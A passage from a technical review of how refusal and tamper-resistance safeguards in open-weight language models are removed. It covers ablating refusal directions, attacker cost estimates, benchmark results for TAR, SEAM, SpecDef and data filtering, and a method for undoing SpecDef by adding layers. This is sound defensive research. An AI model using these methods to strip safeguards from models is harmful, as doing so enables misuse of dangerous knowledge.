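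In a more informative comparison, Ma and colleagues examined six public versions of Qwen2.5 7B that other people had modified to refuse less. Five of them answered 42 to 68 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 20 percent for the original. The share of each weight change that lay inside the estimated subspace ranged from 99 percent to 0.1 percent, and the version with the lowest share still answered 63 percent of the requests. Changes almost entirely outside the subspace can therefore greatly reduce refusal, so counting the subspace's dimensions can't show how hard refusal is to remove.

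### Larger models and several directions

Winninger provides some of the best evidence for premise 4, from four sizes of the Qwen3 reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully after one, three or five directions were removed.

| Model | Unmodified | One direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
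| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Removing one direction stopped most refusals in the smallest model but had little effect in the largest. Removing the difference in means worked no better in the two larger models, with rates of 6 to 7 percent. Removing up to ten random directions from these models had no effect, so the gain from removing three or five directions didn't come from general damage to the models.

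The additional directions are probably not independent pathways to refusal. When Winninger removed them but left the first direction in place, the attack became much weaker. Adding the first direction to Qwen3 8B's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, but adding the second soon made its output incoherent, and adding the third or fourth had almost no effect. The additional directions may carry parts of one mechanism that a single estimated direction misses.

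The result for Qwen3 14B could mean that its refusal occupies more dimensions or that the method is worse at finding them in larger models. The estimates used activations from the last token of the prompt, so they could miss refusal that depends on the written reasoning. Because the comparison covers four models from one family, it also can't separate the effect of dimension from other effects of size.

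### Linear signals of any dimension

In theory, spreading a signal across more dimensions may not be enough to make it harder to remove. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if two groups have the same average activation, no linear predictor fitted with a convex loss (the usual kind) can do better than one that ignores the activations. Projecting out the difference between the averages makes them equal. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) notes that this difference is the only single direction whose removal eliminates all linearly recoverable information about a two-way distinction.

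The result holds for any number of dimensions. Suppose harmful prompts shift the average activation by 1 along each of 100 orthogonal directions. Together these shifts point along one diagonal, and removing that diagonal makes the averages for harmful and harmless prompts equal. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) argues from a linear approximation that spreading refusal over more neurons reduces the damage from removing a few. However, those neurons may still all contribute to one direction.

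Redundancy can still work if the model processes the signal non-linearly. The invented mechanism with three detectors survived the removal of the diagonal because each detector compared its own reading with a threshold. Distinguishing several kinds of harm can also help, because if *k* kinds of harmful prompt each have their own average, making all of these equal to the harmless average can require removing up to *k* directions. Extra dimensions therefore help only if different prompts use them differently and any one of them can trigger refusal.

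### What several directions would cost an attacker

Suppose that a model has *k* redundant directions, each enough to trigger refusal, and that finding one costs *s*. The cost of finding them all is roughly

*C = k × s*

The final edit takes little extra work when there are more dimensions, because an attacker can project out the whole subspace at once. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 per direction for a model with 70 billion parameters. At that rate, ten directions would cost less than $50 and a hundred less than $500, which someone able to run such a model could easily afford.

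The developer's work also grows with *k*. Each round of fail-closed training requires the developer to search for a direction and then train the model further, while the attacker only has to search. Adding directions therefore doesn't give the developer a growing advantage.

This estimate assumes that later directions are about as easy to find as the first. Redundancy might make them harder to find, because the model keeps refusing until the last one is removed. An attacker who could see only whether the model refused might have to try many combinations, such as the 15,504 ways to choose 5 directions from 20 candidates. But an attacker with the weights can also measure the probability of refusal, which may fall before the model stops refusing. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2025) found that removing several directions suppressed refusal more than removing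 one. The search took about eight hours on one graphics processor, even though the number of possible combinations grows much faster than *k*.

The estimate also assumes that the same *k* directions work for every request. If different topics depended on different directions, removing all refusals could require a much larger subspace, but someone interested in only one topic would need just part of that subspace. *s* may also fall as methods improve. Winninger found refusal subspaces in seconds on a laptop where an earlier method took hours, so a tenfold increase in *k* could matter less than a better search method.

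### Damage to the model's abilities

Removing several directions becomes prohibitive only if it also makes the model much less useful. Suppose that each removed direction reduces general ability by a share *δ*, that these losses add up, and that the attacker accepts a total loss of at most *L*. The attacker can then remove

*L / δ* directions

With *L* at 10 percent, the limit that TamperBench uses, an attacker can remove 20 directions if removing each one reduces the model's ability by 0.5 percent, but only two if each reduces it by 5 percent. Redundancy protects the model when it has more directions than the attacker can remove within that limit.

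Removing ten directions is unlikely to cause much damage through their number alone, since they make up only 0.24 percent of a space with 4,096 dimensions. The damage depends on what else those directions carry. In ordinary chat models, a single refusal direction seems to carry little besides refusal. When Ma and colleagues removed one from Qwen2.5 7B, harmful answers rose from 20 to 64 percent, while scores on GSM8K and MMLU fell by only about a point each.

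Evidence on removing several directions is sparse. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* notes that removing each additional direction reduces a model's capacity, but this doesn't establish how much ability the model loses. In Winninger's tests, Qwen3 8B kept its MMLU score after several directions were removed, while Qwen3 14B's score fell for unclear reasons. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured losses of 5 to 30 percent in reasoning models, which is more promising for a defender. If removing further directions did similar damage, an attacker would reach the 10 percent limit after one or two.

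Losses might not add up this way, because two directions could support the same ability or the first removal could do most of the damage. A direct test would be to train models with different numbers of redundant directions, remove newly found directions one at a time, and measure refusal and general ability after each removal. The closest result so far comes from fail-closed models, which lost about 19 percent of their accuracy when an attack stopped refusal by removing neurons rather than directions. Such damage also might not deter attackers who use fine-tuning, which can adjust the weights that safety and useful skills share without deleting them.

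Making refusal harder to remove may also make it harder to correct. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* argues that refusal should be distributed, that steering a model towards safety should preserve its capabilities, and that developers should be able to correct safety behaviour with local edits. But if a developer can adjust refusal locally without harming the model, someone else with the weights may be able to remove it the same way. Tying refusal more closely to general ability would make removal harder, but developers might then be unable to fix mistaken refusals without damaging the model.

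## Defences against fine-tuning and the filtering of training data

Even if a model had many redundant refusal directions, an attacker could retrain it without finding any of them. Some defences therefore make harmful fine-tuning slow or make it ruin the model. Others filter the training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Neither approach tries to change the number of dimensions that refusal occupies, so their results help show whether that number matters when an attacker can retrain the weights.

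### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known defence of the first kind is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become, and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
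3. Apply that gradient to the original model, together with one that preserves its ordinary behaviour.

If *A(θ)* stands for the weights after a simulated attack on the weights *θ*, training minimises

*λ₁ · (average of S(A(θ)) over many attacks) + λ₂ · R(θ)*

*S* is low when the attacked model is still safe. *R* is low when the original model predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to their starting values. TAR is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will respond to later training. Meta-learning is usually used to find weights that make a new task easy to learn, but TAR uses it to make harmful tasks hard to learn.

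TAR approximates the gradient by treating the simulated attack as a fixed shift, ignoring how each change in *θ* would alter the whole attack. If the attack moves a weight from 2 to 5, for example, TAR computes the gradient at 5 and applies it to the weight at 2.

The choice of *S* matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions, which eventually hindered the attacker at every step. For refusal, they used the loss from direct preference optimisation.

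They tested the knowledge version on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy in percent on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25. The general knowledge score is accuracy on MMLU without the related subjects.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other defence, after attack | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
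|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR was far more resistant to fine-tuning than the alternatives, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about ten points. It was much less effective at protecting refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9 percent with TAR and 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. TAR also reduced the MT-Bench score for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

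TAR also protected less well against some attacks that differed from those simulated in training. Rosati and colleagues later varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and found that biological knowledge returned much sooner than the original averages suggest. At four of five learning rates, a TAR model passed 60 percent accuracy after 66 to 126 steps, about three to seven times as many as the unprotected model needed. At the lowest rate, it stayed below 60 percent for the full 510 steps. TAR had therefore made the knowledge harder to recover but had not removed it.

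### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a defence that leaves an attacker able to train the model but is meant to make the result useless. SEAM sets the model's weights so that learning harmful answers makes it lose its general ability.

Let *g_h* be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and *g_b* the gradient on harmless ones. A small training step of size *η* on harmful data changes the weights by *−ηg_h*, which changes the harmless loss by about

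*−η(g_h·g_b)*

Both losses fall if the two gradients point in similar directions, but if they point in opposite directions, the harmless loss rises as the harmful one falls. For example, with *g_h* = (3, 4), *g_b* = (−4, −3) and *η* = 0.01, the harmful loss falls by about 0.25 and the harmless loss rises by about 0.24.

SEAM trains for this opposition directly. Its objective is

*L = L_u + αL_r + β cos(g_h, g_b)*

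where *cos* is the cosine similarity of the gradients. The term *L_u* rewards a high loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage along the way. *L_r* trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Minimising the cosine exactly would require the second derivatives of the loss for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates the necessary gradient by comparing first derivatives at slightly different weights.

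The training lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on kinds of harm that the defence training had not included, and raised the learning rate to make the attacks stronger. Both scores in the table are percentages.

| Attack | Harm score, unprotected | Harm score, SEAM | General ability, unprotected | General ability, SEAM |
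|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

Stronger attacks did make the model's general ability collapse. When Wang and colleagues left the cosine term out of the training, attacks no longer reduced general ability, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause the collapse. However, the weakest attack narrowly succeeded, since Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harm score exceeds 10 percent and its general ability exceeds 30 percent.

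The gradient calculation holds only for small steps near the released weights. Further training changes both gradients, and nothing guarantees that they stay opposed. An attacker who wants a useful model would also train in a way that protects its general ability. Wang and colleagues tried some attacks of this kind, including one that mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. When one example in five was harmful, the harm score was 9.5 percent for SEAM and 76.6 percent for the unprotected model. The researchers leave tests on very large models and attacks designed specifically to avoid the collapse to future work.

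SEAM's cosine term depends on a single angle between two gradients in weight space. A model could meet this condition whether its refusals depended on one activation direction or fifty. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tamirisa and colleagues measured the dimension of refusal.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Developers of these defences have mostly tested them against attacks they chose themselves, which makes their results hard to compare. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to run the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two used harmless data, and one altered internal representations without changing the weights.

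All 21 models failed against at least one attack, with worst harm scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, under the limit on lost capability described earlier. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. The few larger models tested were no more resistant. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under one harmful fine-tuning attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

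Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama 3 8B that the defences' own developers had released. They used TAR, representation rerouting, a related contrastive method (CRL), latent adversarial training and ReFAT. Only two showed any improvement:

- TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format.
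- CRL lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without it.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. On two of the models, four of the defences, including one meant to degrade the model's answers during harmful training, left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended average. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left average harm scores of at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two. The researchers did not test SEAM.

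The defences did better against a weaker attack, which Hossain and colleagues limited to 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. They tuned the settings of two defences against this attack. For Booster, the tuning lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences. Such defences may therefore protect against accidental damage, or against someone who slips a little harmful data into a fine-tuning service, but not against a determined attacker who has the weights.

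TamperBench doesn't measure how many directions refusal occupies, so it can't test premise 4 directly. But its results give no sign that training a model to keep refusing when a direction is removed, as ReFAT does, also makes it keep refusing after fine-tuning. TamperBench didn't test fail-closed alignment, the defence designed most explicitly for redundancy.

### Resistance as slow training

Rosati and colleagues offer a general theory of these defences. They argue that a successful defence against fine-tuning increases the number of steps needed to reach a harmful solution, and they examine what determines that number.

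One factor is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Suppose that the loss depends on two weights, *x* and *y*, and equals

*½(10,000x² + y²)*

A step of size *η* multiplies *x* by *1 − 10,000η*. If *η* exceeds 0.0002, *x* grows at every step and training diverges. At a safe step size of 0.0001, each step reduces *y* by only 0.01 percent, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a step size of 0.5 would halve both weights at once. A single steep direction can therefore slow learning in all the others.

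For a standard accelerated method on a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps that guarantees a remaining error below *ε* is about

*√(2LD²/ε)*

where *L* is the largest curvature and *D* is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. A defender could try to increase *D*, but fine-tuning usually starts close to a solution because pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs. Trapping the attacker in a poor local minimum is also unpromising, since such traps are rare, hard to find and possible to escape. That leaves *L*.

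Rosati and colleagues prove that large singular values in a model's weight matrices can force the curvature up. The simplest case is a model with two weights in a row, whose output for an input *z* is *abz*. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature with respect to *a* is

*(bz)²*

Multiplying *b* by 100 and dividing *a* by 100 leaves every output unchanged, but it multiplies this curvature by 10,000.

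Their defence, SpecDef, does the same with matrices. It writes a weight matrix as *W = UΣVᵀ*, where the diagonal matrix *Σ* holds the singular values. It multiplies the largest of these by a factor *α* to get *Σ′*, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

*W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ*, *C = UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ*, so that *CW′ = W*

The edit requires no training and does not change the function the model computes. Applying it to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds. Even with *α* at one billion, scores on general tests changed by at most about one point.

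In the main experiments, SpecDef enlarged 25 singular values in each of five layers. Rosati and colleagues applied it to a Llama 3.1 8B model in which another method had suppressed biological knowledge. With the factor *α* set to 10,000, every attempt to restore that knowledge, at five learning rates, made the model diverge. Higher factors also defeated training methods that take curvature into account. Smaller factors sometimes sped up training, because they enlarged the gradients without making training unstable.

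SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which would remove one of the main reasons to publish weights. It leaves refusal itself and the activations outside the altered layers unchanged, so removing a refusal direction should work just as well as before. Yet changing 125 singular values gave protection against an attacker who only fine-tunes that no other defence in the comparison matched, so resistance to ordinary fine-tuning evidently doesn't require spreading refusal over more dimensions.

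### What an informed attacker can undo

The protection depends on the attacker leaving the model's structure alone. A large singular value can be split among several layers, because a factor of 1,000,000 is also two factors of 1,000, three of 100 or six of 10. Rosati and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the largest singular value in a network with *n* layers is *M*, an attacker can reduce it to

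*M^(1/k)*

by adding at most *(k − 1)n* linear layers, without changing what the model computes. The model grows in proportion to *k*, while the obstacle shrinks to its *k*-th root. A defender who squares *M* therefore only forces the attacker to double *k*.

This held in a model with 360 million parameters, with SpecDef applied to all its layers. Restoring normal training required a model about 4 times as large when *α* was 100,000, 6 times at one million and 10 times at ten million. At the highest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That would deter someone with a single small computer, but hardly a well-funded group.

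A companion theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. Under standard assumptions, such as bounded inputs and well-behaved activation functions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs. Rosati and colleagues conclude that any defence that works by slowing harmful training is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

This conclusion applies most clearly to defences that, like SpecDef, raise curvature without changing what the model computes. TAR also appears to delay the attacker, but it does change what the model computes, so the theorem doesn't determine exactly how hard it is to undo. The conclusion is even harder to apply to SEAM, because SEAM relies on the angle between two gradients rather than on steepness. How well SEAM resists informed attackers remains an empirical question.

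The theorem doesn't cover protections that rely on something other than the speed of training. Rosati and colleagues mention functional encryption, which would let people use a model without exposing all of its workings, and hardware that runs only approved versions, but they built neither. The theorem also doesn't involve the dimension of refusal, since the amount of training an attacker needs depends on the singular values of the weights and the number of layers.

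### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All the defences so far leave harmful knowledge in the model for an attacker to recover. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that methods requiring little compute and no fine-tuning raised attack success on TAR and SEAM models from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. They conclude that robust protection requires eliminating the harmful knowledge.

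O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats by filtering related text out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents. In the stricter version, they removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the total. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and let many of them back in. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

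The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of relatively harmless knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not affect the models' general abilities.

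The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of biological text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid representation rerouting, but it didn't bring back knowledge that the filtered models had never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the bottleneck may be good training material, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

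A 2026 re-test by Rosati and colleagues gives some reason for caution. When they fine-tuned the strictly filtered model at their highest learning rate, it exceeded 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps. At the next rate down, it had reached only 48 percent after 510 steps. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Rosati and colleagues reported scores on the standard test, where the filtered model began at 41 percent. Some of the gain could come from learning the shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues had tried to exclude. Still, the difference between the two learning rates shows that the number of steps is clearly not enough to describe an attack's strength.

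### Knowledge supplied from outside

Filtering can't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering therefore protects less when a model can search the web, although anyone who can find the text that way could also read it without a model.

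Rerouting helped with this problem because it disrupted the model's use of biological text in the prompt. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to attacks on the model's internal representations. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. Fine-tuning can remove the rerouting, and the two defences cover different weaknesses only while the rerouting is in place.

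O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This did not convincingly improve on filtering and sometimes raised scores on the test, perhaps because even false biological text helped the models guess. They tested fairly weak models on one subject, so their results don't show how well a larger model could reconstruct missing facts from related knowledge the filter left in.

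The method also seems to work for only some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works better against harmful knowledge than against harmful propensities. A detailed scientific fact may appear in only a small share of the training documents, and a model that has never seen it can't easily work it out. Insulting someone, or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no rare information, so a model can learn to do it from ordinary text or a few examples.

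This distinction explains why the robustness of filtered models is weak evidence about the dimension of refusal. Removing a refusal direction can release an answer that the model is able to give, but it can't add facts that are missing from the weights. An attacker has to provide those facts, through training data or in the prompt, and this would take the same effort whether refusal occupied one direction or a hundred. In the formula for training steps, filtering probably increases *D*, the distance to a model that has the knowledge, and the theorem about singular values doesn't imply that this distance is any shorter.

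O'Brien and colleagues did not test refusal either. They skipped instruction tuning, the stage at which developers usually teach a model to refuse, so their filtered models resisted attack without a trained refusal mechanism. A chat model built on filtered data would still need one for harms that depend on the model's willingness to help or on text supplied in the prompt, and that mechanism could be as easy to remove as in any other model.
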